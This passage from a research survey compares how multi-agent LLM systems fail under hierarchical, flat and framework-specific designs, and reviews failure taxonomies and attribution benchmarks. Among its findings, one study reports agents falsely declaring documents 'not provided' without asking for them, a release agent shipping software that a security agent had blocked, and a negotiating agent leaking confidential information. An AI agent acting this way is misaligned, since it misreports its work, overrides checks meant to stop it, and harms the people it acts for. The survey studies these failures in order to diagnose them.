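Having an agent compare or recheck answers still helps with newer models. But none of these newer studies repeats the comparison of linear, flat and hierarchical groups on the same tasks with 2026 models, so the benefit of hierarchy itself is still unproven.

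### Lost and damaged messages

The ranking reverses when the fault is in a message. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or damaged messages between agents working on 100 web, office and coding tasks. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models. The flat workflow completed 53.0% of the tasks, the sequential one 3.3%, and the hierarchical one, in which a supervisor directs a worker, 3.2%.

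The flat workflow did better because it sent a second copy of the worker's evidence straight to the agent that made the final decision, and the faults at the last handoff affected only the other copy. When a fault occurred before the two copies took separate routes, the workflows differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. A hierarchy could also send a second copy, so the experiment provides little evidence about who should make the decisions.

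The scoring also made some workflows almost certain to fail when evidence was lost. On some tasks, a correct answer counted as a failure unless the expected evidence arrived with it, and these workflows had only one route for that evidence.

The timing of the fault mattered for a similar reason. On administrative web tasks with DeepSeek, the hierarchical workflow succeeded 62.5% of the time after losing a tool result, because the worker could often look again. It never succeeded after losing the final evidence, because by then no agent was searching.

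Incomplete messages are harder to notice than missing ones. Among failures with full detection records, 76.2% of those caused by partial content gave no immediate sign of trouble, while those caused by a missing final message always did. If the patent agent's report arrives with half its patents cut off, the chief editor may assume there are few patents.

In Zhou and colleagues' tests of protective measures, different failures needed different remedies. Resending messages and removing duplicates repaired 67.9% of the failures, and checking the evidence repaired the other 32.1%, with no overlap. Evidence checks stopped helping once the same fault reached every route, because no sound copy remained. Changing the model recovered at most 4.5% of failures, while changing to the flat workflow recovered at least 19.3%.

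### When the orchestrator is faulty

In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, the faulty agent was always one that did the work, such as a coder or debater. This favours hierarchy, because the judge, which is meant to catch errors, was never faulty.

A faulty orchestrator will probably do more damage than a faulty worker, because it usually assigns the work at the start and combines the results at the end. *Sherlock* (2025) reports an experiment with faults at every step of more than 100 workflows. Faults in the last step did the most harm, followed by faults in the first, and steps that combined many inputs were especially vulnerable. Workers may also fail to correct the orchestrator's mistakes. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an LLM agent typically builds on flawed input without questioning it, whereas a human colleague might check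 whether it makes sense.

Few experiments directly compare faults in the agents that set tasks with faults in the agents that carry them out. Huang and colleagues did so in a side experiment on programming. Camel scored 25.3 with a faulty task-setter and 29.3 with a faulty worker, and MetaGPT scored 22.0 and 26.8 respectively. The gaps are only seven or eight problems out of 164. The paper describes the test as one of rewritten roles, but the worker scores are identical to those for altered messages, so the test may compare two different kinds of fault.

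They also made two AgentVerse agents faulty at once. On the arithmetic questions, the score was 14 when they rewrote the roles of the solver and the critic, and 2 when they rewrote the roles of the solver and the planner. When they altered messages instead, the scores were 14 and 12, a difference of one question. They did not test a faulty planner alone.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison. It seeded a single false claim and counted the agents that later stated it or relied on it. In LangGraph, the claim spread to 100% of the agents when it started with the supervisor, compared with 9.7% when it started with a worker. In CrewAI, another orchestration framework, starting at the central agent made the effect 6.29 times larger.

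They model the spread much like an infection. The chance that an agent newly adopts the claim in one round is

$$P(\text{adopt}) = 1-\prod_{j}(1-\beta s_j)$$

where $s_j$ is the probability that agent $j$, which sends it messages, already relies on the claim, and $\beta$ is the chance that one such sender passes it on. For centralised groups the fitted $\beta$ is 0.67. A worker that keeps hearing a false claim from its supervisor therefore has a 67% chance of relying on it after one round and 96% after three. In decentralised groups $\beta$ is 0.37 and the claim spread more slowly, but it still reached about 98% of the group. Peers may have more time to notice an error, but they are not immune to it.

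Xie and colleagues measured belief in a false claim and not failed tasks, so their figures cannot be set against Huang and colleagues' losses. A rough calculation can still show how much the missing orchestrator faults matter. Suppose a faulty worker costs a hierarchical group 5.5 points and any faulty member costs a flat group 10.5, as in the main experiment. Suppose also that a faulty orchestrator costs 30 points, which is close to what Camel and MetaGPT lost when their task-setters were faulty. If the orchestrator causes a share $q$ of the faults, the hierarchical group's average loss is

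$$5.5(1-q) + 30q$$

This reaches 10.5 when $q$ is about 20%. If each member of a group of four is equally likely to be the faulty one, $q$ is 25% and the hierarchical group loses 11.6 points, slightly more than the flat group.

Estimates of the orchestrator's share of failures vary widely. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) attributes most failures in four GPT-4o systems to the orchestrator, and as many as 79% in one of them, while *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) attributes 18–29% to orchestrators and planners. These are shares of failures, not faults, so if an orchestrator's mistakes are more likely to ruin a task, its share of the faults is smaller and hierarchy may keep some of its advantage. An experiment that gave each agent, including the orchestrator, the same fault in turn would measure the loss that is now assumed to be 30 points.

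## How much the orchestration framework itself changes the result

Several of the systems in the fault experiments, such as MetaGPT and AgentVerse, have their own code for passing messages and handling errors. When one of them loses more points than another, the cause may be its chain of command or a detail as small as how its code handles a badly formatted reply. General-purpose frameworks raise the same problem. If one developer builds a centralised group in LangGraph and another builds a hierarchical group in AgentScope, a difference in their results could come from the organisation or the software.

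### The same job in two frameworks

LangGraph, made by the company LangChain, runs a job as a graph. According to LangChain's *Graph API* documentation, the graph has a shared state, a set of named values. Its nodes are functions that read the state and return changes to it, and its edges determine which node runs next. A node can call a language model or run ordinary code. The run advances in rounds called super-steps, and nodes that run in parallel do so in the same super-step. If the developer turns on checkpoints, LangGraph saves the state between super-steps so a stopped run can resume.

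The battery report could take either of these forms in LangGraph:

```
centralised
    plan -> research (4 copies in parallel) -> edit -> end

hierarchical
    plan -> technical section + commercial section -> edit -> end
    each section: assign -> research (2 copies) -> combine
```

In the centralised version, the chief editor's model writes four assignments in the plan node, and a feature called Send starts one copy of the research node for each. In the hierarchical version, each section is a smaller graph with its own editor. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) lists such nested graphs as the typical pattern for multi-agent research, though none of its worked examples uses them.

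If the patent search fails, the technical section returns control to the main graph, where the chief editor decides what to do. Adding one edge from the failed search back to the section's assign node would let the technical editor attempt a repair first. Local repair is a feature of holonic organisation, so a small code change made for convenience can alter which organisational form an experiment tests.

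AgentScope passes messages between agents. In version 2.0, as AgentScope's *Agent Team* documentation describes, a leader agent creates workers and exchanges messages with them through built-in tools, and each worker keeps its own state. AgentScope's orchestration guide describes another method, which is to give one agent to another as a tool. A developer can nest such tools to make layers:

```
centralised
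    chief_editor(tools = [papers, industry, patents, news])

hierarchical
    technical_editor(tools = [papers, patents])
    commercial_editor(tools = [industry, news])
    chief_editor(tools = [technical_editor, commercial_editor])
```

The two centralised versions have the same chain of command but differ in what determines which agents run and when. In the LangGraph version, the code guarantees that all four searches happen before editing starts. In the AgentScope version, the chief editor's model chooses which agents to call and in what order, so it could skip the patent search. LangGraph can also let a model choose the route, and AgentScope also has fixed-order pipelines. But a developer who used the most convenient pattern in each would be comparing fixed routes with routes chosen by a model, probably without meaning to.

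### Choices that come with the software

Both frameworks also settle details that a description of the organisation usually leaves out.

| Choice | LangGraph | AgentScope |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent sees | The shared state, or only what the developer passes through Send | Its own history, plus messages from other agents |
| What happens after an error | A retried node starts again from the beginning | Temporary model failures trigger a retry, and a fallback model can take over |
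| How parallel results combine | A merging rule for each value | A list of replies, gathered in parallel or one at a time |
| When a run stops | No node has work left, or the run reaches 10,007 super-steps | The agent finishes its reply, or reaches an optional token limit |

The first choice matters when a group changes during a run. AgentScope has a message hub, which sends each agent's messages to all the others, but an agent that joins late does not receive the earlier ones. If a replacement patent agent joins the battery group halfway through, it may repeat a search that the others have already discussed. An observer could easily blame peer organisation for this duplicated work, although the cause is a default of the hub. (The same guide covers voice chat rooms, which version 2.0.0 removed for rebuilding, so developers should check that the hub still works this way in their version.)

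Retries can have side effects. LangGraph saves checkpoints between nodes, not within them, so if a node buys a patent report and then fails, a retry buys the report again. LangChain advises developers to write nodes that are safe to repeat. Developers also choose how many retries to allow. In Pearson and colleagues' database example, the state includes a count of attempts, and a failed query goes back for correction until the attempts run out.

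AgentScope handles more of this inside the library, and its behaviour has changed quickly. Its *Release notes* (2026) list a fix in version 2.0.1, from June, that made retries consistent across model providers. Before that, the same team of agents could have failed more often with one provider than with another. The same version added a setting for a fallback model, which takes over when the main model is unavailable. In an experiment, this can turn a team of identical models into a mixed one.

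LangGraph lets the developer attach a rule to each value for merging parallel updates, such as adding new findings to a list. According to *StateGraph*, an independent reference guide, without a rule a later update replaces an earlier one, and two updates in the same super-step cause an error. The error is easy to notice. AgentScope can run several agents in parallel for speed or one at a time for a repeatable order.

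LangGraph's limit of 10,007 super-steps barely constrains a run, and it doesn't control spending, because one super-step can contain many model calls. Before version 2.0.5, released in July, AgentScope ended an agent's reply if a response contained only the model's reasoning. Now the agent continues working. Updating AgentScope could therefore make agents seem to give up less often, even with the same model and organisation.

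### What the framework benchmark measured

*Understanding Multi-Agent LLM Frameworks* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) compared LangGraph with several other frameworks, though not AgentScope. It reports that a framework's design can multiply latency (response time) by more than 100, lower planning accuracy by as much as 30%, and reduce the success rate on coordination tasks from over 90% to under 30%. Each figure comes from a different experiment, and only the latency experiment directly compared complete frameworks.

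| Result | What varied | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Latency 1.3 to 117 times that of a direct model call | The framework | Software, especially one simulation engine |
| Memory score between 6.1% and 23.8% | The framework and its history settings | Software settings |
| Planning accuracy down by about 30 points | The format of one agent's plan | A software default |
| Coordination success from above 90% to below 30% | Which agents could message each other | Organisation |

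To measure latency, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini "What is 2+2?" 50 times through each framework. LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenAgents added little to the time of a direct call, while CrewAI, Agno and OpenAI's kit added progressively more. The extreme result came from Concordia, a framework for role-play simulations, which placed the sum on a sheet of paper in a dimly lit room and had a game master narrate the agent's response. Its result is therefore a poor reason to expect a 100-fold difference between ordinary frameworks. A trivial question also exaggerates the relative slowdown, since half a second of overhead doubles the time of a half-second call but barely affects a two-minute job.

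In the memory test, which used one fixed model, each framework's score varied widely with its memory settings. OpenAI's kit scored 6.1% when agents could see 50 tokens of history and 20.6% when they could see 8,192. LangGraph ranged from 12.8% to 23.8% depending on how it stored and retrieved earlier material. A comparison of the two frameworks could therefore favour either one, depending on the settings.

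In the planning test, a single agent answered maths and general knowledge questions with no plan, with a plan in CrewAI's strict format, and with a plan in free text. The strict format lowered accuracy in 18 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. On general knowledge, the small model Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from 69.9% to 37.6%, and 41% of its responses broke the format. Losing 41% of answers at random would reduce accuracy from 69.9% to about 41%, so formatting explains most of the fall.

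Format errors do not explain the results for stronger models. GPT-4.1 never broke the format but still fell from 86% to 60% on competition maths. In Orogat and colleagues' table, free-text plans lowered accuracy in 14 of the 21 combinations, though by one point or less in three of them. This gives less support than they suggest for their recommendation of free-text plans, which they say maintain or improve accuracy in most settings. On school maths, GPT-4.1 did even worse with a free-text plan (78.2%) than with a strict one (80.7%). Planning itself seems to have lowered accuracy in some cases, whatever the format.

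The coordination test gave puzzles to networks of 4 to 100 agents. In one puzzle, all the agents had to settle on the same value. They did so consistently only when every agent could message every other, and then it took three rounds regardless of the number of agents. In another puzzle, agents had to form pairs. With 100 agents, full connection scored 0.42, lower than the 0.68 scored by a sparse network built around well-connected hubs.

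These large effects come from changing which agents can talk to each other while holding the software constant. They are weaker evidence about the effects of central control. Orogat and colleagues describe one arrangement as centralised, with messages passing through a hub, but they simulated it by connecting every agent to every other agent. Their hierarchical arrangement changed the routes for messages but gave no agent the authority to assign work.

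### Format errors that look like failures of organisation

A framework can usually pass on an agent's output only if the output is in a particular format. AgentVerse, one of the two hierarchical systems in the fault experiments, begins by having a model recruit a fixed number of agents and list them in a set format. If the program cannot read the list, the group never starts work.

In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) rebuilt more than 20 published agent systems in one codebase, with the same inputs and settings, and checked each against the original. (This is a different Huang from the one who led the fault experiments.) For one of the systems, AgentVerse, they sorted the failures that occurred when it ran on Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small model, into wrong answers and format errors. Format errors made up 57% of the failures on a maths benchmark and 53% on a general knowledge benchmark.

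In more than half of the failed cases, the group produced no final answer to judge, so the final scores alone don't show whether recruiting a team and having it discuss the question makes answers worse. Similar errors occurred in two other systems, MAD and DyLAN.

Format errors also affect some organisations more than others, because a group with more handoffs sends more messages that can go wrong. Suppose each message has a 2% chance of being unreadable, and one unreadable message ends the run. As in the simple error model, the risk grows with each message, so an agent that produces one formatted message loses 2% of its runs, while a group that exchanges ten loses 18%. If the framework retries each unreadable message once, and the second attempt is as reliable as the first, the group's loss falls to 0.4%. A single retry, which the developer may not know is there, could therefore remove nearly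 all of the 16-point gap between a group and a single agent.

Scoring can introduce an even larger error. On the maths benchmark with Llama-3.3-70B, AgentVerse scored 79.0% when a language model extracted and checked its answers, and 25.6% under a rule that compared text. Another system, MAV, ranked first under the same language-model scoring and tenth under a different text rule. Huang, Ye and colleagues found that the two scoring methods based on language models agreed with human judgements more than 98% of the time, while the best text rule agreed 65% of the time.

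GPT-4.1 made no formatting errors in the planning test, which suggests that stronger models make fewer of them. But studies of organisation from 2023 to 2025 often used small or older models. Unless the researchers counted formatting errors separately, part of the reported coordination penalty may come from outputs that could not be parsed.

### Separating the team from the rules

Researchers can avoid mixing up causes by building software that lets them change each part of the organisation separately. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, IMACS, which runs on AgentScope 2.0. It has separate settings for the team (its roles, its models and who is accountable for the result), how members coordinate (such as direct supervision or mutual adjustment), and how their work is combined (such as voting or debate).

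IMACS provides a method and a small amount of data, with most results based on ten questions per condition. Its most useful result is an unplanned measure of chance variation. The researchers moved the "accountable" label from one agent to another, or removed it, in groups that voted or debated. Those procedures never used the label, so the three versions were effectively identical. Their scores came within 4 points of one another when averaged over three repeats, but differed by an average of 17 points within a single run. Chance alone should produce differences of this size in any study with ten questions and one run per condition.

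In another procedure, the accountable agent writes the final answer. Moving the accountability label to the other agent raised the score by about 8 points on questions that require combining several facts. The score rose in all three repeats, but three repeats would agree on a direction by chance a quarter of the time. More importantly, the two agents ran on different models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, so moving the label also changed which model wrote the answer. The result therefore reflects how well each model suited its job. Testing accountability itself would require giving both agents the same model.

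Chen and colleagues argue that the team and the combining procedure are fully independent because no procedure has access to the label showing who is accountable. But in their own experiment, one procedure uses that label to choose its writer. They also never vary the coordination rule alone. Their ready-made organisations differ in several ways, and the gaps between them, at most 20 points in one run, are close to the noise they measured. Their tool for choosing a procedure reached 82% accuracy, but only in a simulation with no language model, where the researchers set in advance which procedure suited each type of task. For now, IMACS is therefore more valuable as a way to run experiments than for its results.

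### How to make a fair comparison

Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, proposes comparing seven versions of an agent system in order to isolate the contribution of each design choice, but gives no results. The same principle applies when comparing organisations across frameworks:

1. Write down the organisation before choosing the software: who assigns work, who may refuse it, and who acts after a failure. Then build the same rules in each framework.
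2. Fix the exact versions of the model and the framework, and turn off fallback models.
3. Compare the full text that reaches the model. AgentScope 2.0.5, for example, can add the time and the progress of the plan before each step. Small additions may not matter, but instructions can. In Orogat and colleagues' tests, calling an agent a "data scientist" changed almost nothing, while telling it which steps to follow raised its score on one dataset from 65 to 95.
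4. Give every agent the same tools, with the same descriptions, in both frameworks.
5. Set one token budget for the whole group, including managers and retries.
6. Pass the same history to each role explicitly, and turn off automatic summaries or apply the same one everywhere.
7. Retry the same errors the same number of times.
8. Use one stopping rule, such as a finished report or an exhausted budget.
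9. Use the same tasks and random seeds in every condition, and repeat each run, because a seed does not guarantee that a hosted model will give the same output.
10. Score all the answers in the same way, and count format errors and crashes separately from wrong answers.

Matching everything in this way helps measure the effect of the organisation, but it also removes much of what makes the frameworks different. Wang and colleagues connected both frameworks to their simulated factory through thin adapters, so their experiment is weak evidence of how the frameworks behave with ordinary settings. Repeating it with the defaults left on would provide better evidence.

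A small version of the design would test centralised and hierarchical groups in both LangGraph and AgentScope. With 100 tasks and three repeats, these four conditions would require $2 \times 2 \times 100 \times 3 = 1{,}200$ runs. Testing a single agent in each framework would add 600 runs and is worth including, because any difference between the two single agents must come from the software or from chance. At the prices in Agha and Miqdad's unit-test experiment, all 1,800 runs would cost about $420.

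The researcher can then calculate two quantities from the success rates, where $C$ and $H$ stand for centralised and hierarchical groups and the subscripts for the two frameworks:

$$\text{effect of hierarchy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(H_L - C_L) + (H_A - C_A)\right]$$

$$\text{dependence on framework} = (H_L - C_L) - (H_A - C_A)$$

If about half of all runs succeed, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly 6 points for the first and 11 points for the second. Halving either margin takes four times as many runs. These margins apply to these 100 tasks. Conclusions about other tasks are less certain, so extra money is usually better spent on new tasks than on more repeats.

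Two invented sets of results show why both quantities matter:

| | LangGraph, centralised | LangGraph, hierarchical | AgentScope, centralised | AgentScope, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 62% | 52% | 54% | 44% |
| Second case | 62% | 48% | 50% | 52% |

In the first case, hierarchy lowers the score by 10 points in both frameworks, which is good evidence that the organisation is responsible. In the second, it lowers the score by 14 points in LangGraph and raises it by 2 in AgentScope. The average, a 6-point drop, describes neither framework. A researcher who found this should check whether a retry, a shortened history or some other default still differs between the two before drawing any conclusion about hierarchy.

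## Failure records: what goes wrong and whether the cause can be traced

Scores measure how often a group of agents fails, but someone has to read a failed run's trace to learn what went wrong. Researchers have sorted large numbers of traces by type of failure, and since 2025 they have also tested whether a language model can identify the agent and step responsible.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

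Most of this work builds on the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) of Cemri and colleagues. They read 150 traces without a prepared list of failures and drew up categories from what they found. Several annotators then labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

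where $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the annotators reached 0.88.

Reading traces by hand is slow, so Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model to label more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks. Its labels matched the human ones 94% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 74%, which is high because most kinds of failure are absent from most traces. The shares below depend on the model's labels, so the kappa of 0.88 between human annotators overstates their reliability.

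| Category | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
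| Verification | 24% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The category names don't reliably show how many of these failures are coordination failures. The largest item under misalignment between agents is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can also happen when an agent works alone. Without that item, the category falls to 19% of the failures. A missing check, by contrast, is often a coordination failure. Withholding information, which many people would think of first, accounts for less than 1% of the failures.

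The shares also depend on which traces the researchers include. An earlier version of the paper, based on about 200 traces, gave 42%, 37% and 21%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes those figures.

### Why the shares do not identify a bad form of organisation

The seven frameworks fail in different ways. AppWorld, in which a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app, often stopped too early. Cemri and colleagues suggest this happens because a supervisor with no fixed workflow has no obvious signal that the job is complete. HyperAgent, in which a planner directs specialist programmers, mostly repeated steps and checked its work incorrectly.

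That may be right, but the two systems also did different tasks. AppWorld's agents handled everyday tasks such as email and music, while HyperAgent's fixed software bugs. An agent that keeps rerunning a failing test will repeat steps however the system is organised. AG2 solved maths problems, and Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web browser and a coder, answered general research questions. The models and prompts also differed.

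Another problem with shares is that they must add up to 100%. If a developer halves the design failures in a group with the average profile and changes nothing else, verification failures rise from 24% to 31% of the total, even though their number stays the same. Adding a checker to a group that lacks one also introduces incorrect checking as a new kind of failure, even if the checker prevents many other failures.

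ChatDev and MetaGPT can be compared more closely because both write programs in the style of a software company and Cemri and colleagues ran both on the same tasks. MetaGPT had fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev but more verification failures. ChatDev probably had fewer verification failures because it has separate phases for review and testing. This difference concerns who checks the work, and either a centralised or a hierarchical organisation could include such phases.

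Cemri and colleagues also changed the organisation of two systems. In ChatDev, they let work return to earlier stages until a senior agent approved it, which raised success on a set of small programs from 25.0% to 40.6%. Better role instructions alone raised it to 34.4%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 32 programs, in which case ChatDev would have solved five more with the new structure than with the original, and two more than with better instructions. In AG2, with GPT-4 on maths problems, a new structure with a separate verifier raised accuracy from 84.75% to 85.5%, while better prompts raised it to 89.75%. In both systems, much of the improvement that a developer might have credited to structure came from wording.

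Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to connect forms of organisation to MAST's categories using three questions from their forecasting experiment. In one, debate removed a correct minority view from the answer. In another, the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident forecast without checking that the earlier stages had found any real evidence. In the third, agents under pressure to agree settled near the midpoint of their guesses, a failure that didn't fit any MAST category well. They think a developer could predict a group's likely failures from its design. The idea is reasonable, but they chose one example for each form after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new questions.

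### Right answers from teams that hardly cooperate

*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) applied MAST to adaptive teams, in which a program learns the agents' roles and message links from training examples. Each team was trained on one of six subjects, such as law or science, and tested on all six. A language model then sorted the errors in 100 logs of teams working outside the subject they were trained on. About 59% of the errors fell into six types related to roles and connections, such as disobeying a role or ignoring another agent's input.

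In one log, an agent assigned to extract legal text attempted a physics calculation. In another, a validator ignored the answer it was supposed to check and solved the problem again. Teams could still reach the right answer this way, because one model could often solve the problem alone. This is what So and colleagues call illusory coordination.

They measure how well agents keep to their roles with

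$$R_i = S_{1,i}\,(1 - S_{2,i})$$

where $S_{1,i}$ is the similarity between agent $i$'s output and its role description, and $S_{2,i}$ is the average similarity between its output and those of the other agents. A team trained on law scored 41.8% on science questions, slightly better than the 38.9% of a team trained on science, although its role score was only 22% of what it had been on legal questions. The measure has a weakness, however. Agents that independently reach the same correct answer will write similar text, which lowers their score even if each has done its job.

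So and colleagues also argue that adaptive teams transfer poorly to new subjects. Their example is the law-trained team, which scored 63.5% on law but averaged 55.8% on the other five subjects. That drop may be because the other subjects are harder, since teams trained on those five subjects averaged 56.3% on them, only 0.5 percentage points more than the law-trained team.

A separate test compared the effects of reusing roles and message links learned on other subjects. Reusing the links changed accuracy by between −5.4 and +2.8 points, while reusing the roles lowered it by 8.6 to 18.6 points. Much of that loss may come from one team, which was trained on true-or-false questions and kept answering "true" or "false" to multiple-choice ones. It scored 0.6% on the legal questions, while the other four teams trained on other subjects averaged 60.2%.

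The links between agents had little effect here, but in the puzzles of Orogat and colleagues they largely determined whether a group succeeded. No agent could finish those puzzles without hearing from others. Here each agent saw the whole question and could answer it alone, so a bad connection did little harm. Changing who talks to whom should therefore matter most when agents hold different information.

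### Agents that work for different people

MAST describes agents that share a goal and usually a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that represent different people or organisations. A buyer's agent might negotiate with a seller's, or a lawyer's agent might need a document that another firm's agent holds. Each agent ran in its own sealed environment with private files and could reach the others only by message.

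The researchers identified 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios. They sorted these into four groups: finding and using other agents, keeping a correct shared picture, checking claims, and acting properly for one's principal. By their mapping, five modes also appear in MAST in much the same form, six are more acute versions of MAST modes, seven have no counterpart there, and two change meaning. For example, withholding information is a failure in a team but may be a negotiator's duty.

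The researchers leave out three MAST failure modes because they presuppose a shared process: losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps. Repeating steps is the most common failure in MAST's data, but some repetition is still counted under another category. The researchers describe agents that kept asking a peer for something it had already said was unavailable, and teams stuck in endless rounds of questions. They classify this as failing to use a peer's answer.

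A common new failure mode was declaring a document missing without asking for it. In an antitrust case, the lead agent reported that an expert's report and a sales spreadsheet were "not provided", but it had not contacted the two agents that held them. Although a directory of agents was always available, whether a lead contacted its peers depended mainly on whether the task named the documents they held. In the battery report, the chief editor might write that no patent data exists if nobody has told it that the patent agent has some.

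The researchers found no case in which an agent re-fetched a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents did sometimes compare a claim with evidence they already had, but noticing a contradiction often changed nothing. In a simulated security incident, an analyst told the lead that it had isolated the wrong computer. The lead refused to reverse its decision, and the analyst's own official record still named the wrong computer. In another run, a security agent blocked a software release and the release agent shipped it anyway. Correct warnings helped little among peers who had no authority to stop one another, so such groups need a rule that makes a block binding.

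Such failures do not always affect the final score. Two agents negotiating compensation for a service failure agreed on $24,000 and passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the failure, and scored 4 out of 10 for this in a separate assessment of its conduct.

This study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Other language models did much of the labelling, with people checking the important cases. Each model ran mainly in the software that suits it best, such as Claude in Claude Code, so the effects of model and software are hard to separate. In the only family of tasks where the study compared a central coordinator with direct exchange between agents, neither consistently did better.

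### Naming the agent and the step

A taxonomy describes the kind of failure, but a developer who wants to repair a system also needs to know where it happened. The task of failure attribution is to name the responsible agent and the decisive step in a failed run. A step is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, with everything before it unchanged and everything after it free to adjust. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts:

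$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{correcting step } t \text{ makes the run succeed}\,\}$$

Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step, because an agent may act many times in one run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. In a centralised group, the agent score can also make a weak method look better than it is. If the orchestrator caused 60% of the failures, a program that always blamed it would be right 60% of the time without reading the failure records.

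The standard benchmark, Who&When, comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). According to *FALAT* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Of these runs, 126 come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a team for each task, and 58 from Magentic-One. In 2025 the best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, while accuracy for the exact step was 14.2%. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 did not solve the problem.

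Accuracy has since improved a good deal. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) starts from the observation that several agents may faithfully copy an error before it reaches the final answer. In one run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the answer. Tracing the answer back leads to both steps, although only the second was wrong.

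BLADE therefore works in three stages:

1. A model estimates which earlier steps each step depends on.
2. It examines at most two of those sources for each step, and judges whether the later agent used the source properly, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one.
3. It reads the whole run again with these findings and picks the decisive step. It can choose any step, including one with no finding against it.

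Guo and colleagues rebuilt seven other methods on the same decision model, so that differences between models would not affect the comparison, and tested them and BLADE on 1,228 failed runs. BLADE had the best or joint-best step accuracy on every set of runs. Adding the second stage to the first raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on the four sets where they tried it. The gain is small, but a program given only a record of who depended on whom did little better than one that just read the run.

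BLADE found the exact step where the error occurred in 18 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (31.0%). A method that repeatedly halves the run to locate the error also found it in 18, and reading the whole run found it in 14. With so few runs, BLADE's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 20% to 43%.

Rerunning a failed job gives stronger evidence of what caused the failure than reading its log. *AgenTracer* (2026) describes a small model trained on runs that researchers had either replayed with one step corrected or deliberately spoiled at a known step. On Who&When, it beat much larger general models by up to 18%. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge that can run code and tests while investigating failures on a software benchmark. Its agreement with human labels reached a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 among the humans, although some of the models it used benefited little from being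 able to run code.

### One cause or several

Attribution scoring allows only one correct explanation for each failure. Suppose in the battery report the chief editor asks vaguely for "the market figure", the industry agent adds up the wrong column, and the chief editor doesn't check the sum. Correcting any one of these errors might save the report. Under the earliest-step rule, the vague request counts as the cause, so a program that identifies the addition error instead scores zero.

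Attributing a failure to the earliest mistake that could explain it probably biases results against orchestrators, because they act first. This bias may account for part of the large share of failures that some studies attribute to them.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a benchmark that allows several valid expert explanations of the same failure. Models did much better on it, and the paper concludes that earlier studies reported low scores largely because they accepted only one answer. Having several explanations is more useful to a developer, who can fix any of the causes, than to an auditor who has to assign responsibility to one party.

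Automatic judges also disagree with each other. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models given the same final response, correct answer and definitions sometimes attributed the same failure to different causes. Many of the failed runs had finished without an error signal, so the judges had only the meaning of the text as evidence. An organisation that relies on a single automatic judge should therefore have people recheck a sample of its verdicts.

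### Whether organisation affects traceability

*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes single-agent runs from its attribution tests because programs already identify the cause of failure correctly in nearly all of them. Attribution is clearly harder with several agents, but it is less clear which form of organisation makes it hardest.

Guo and colleagues report results for different kinds of groups. Three of their five sets come from *Who&When Pro* (2026), a much larger benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. *Who&When Pro* produced these failures by replaying part of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error at a known step.

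| Runs | Organisation | Errors | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | Centralised | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| CaptainAgent | Team assembled for each task | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Magentic-One | Centralised | Injected | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| MetaGPT | Pipeline | Injected | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| DyLAN | Debate | Injected | 59.2% | 56.6% |

All eight methods found injected errors most easily in the centralised system. This fits the idea that a single orchestrator keeps the evidence in one place, while a debate scatters it. The methods did not agree on whether errors were easier to find in pipelines or debates, as three of the eight did better on DyLAN (a debate) than on MetaGPT (a pipeline).

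But the runs with natural errors, the hardest in the table, also came from the same centralised system. Its two rows differ by 50 points, about twice the gap between centralised and debating groups, so how an error arose matters at least as much as how the agents are organised.

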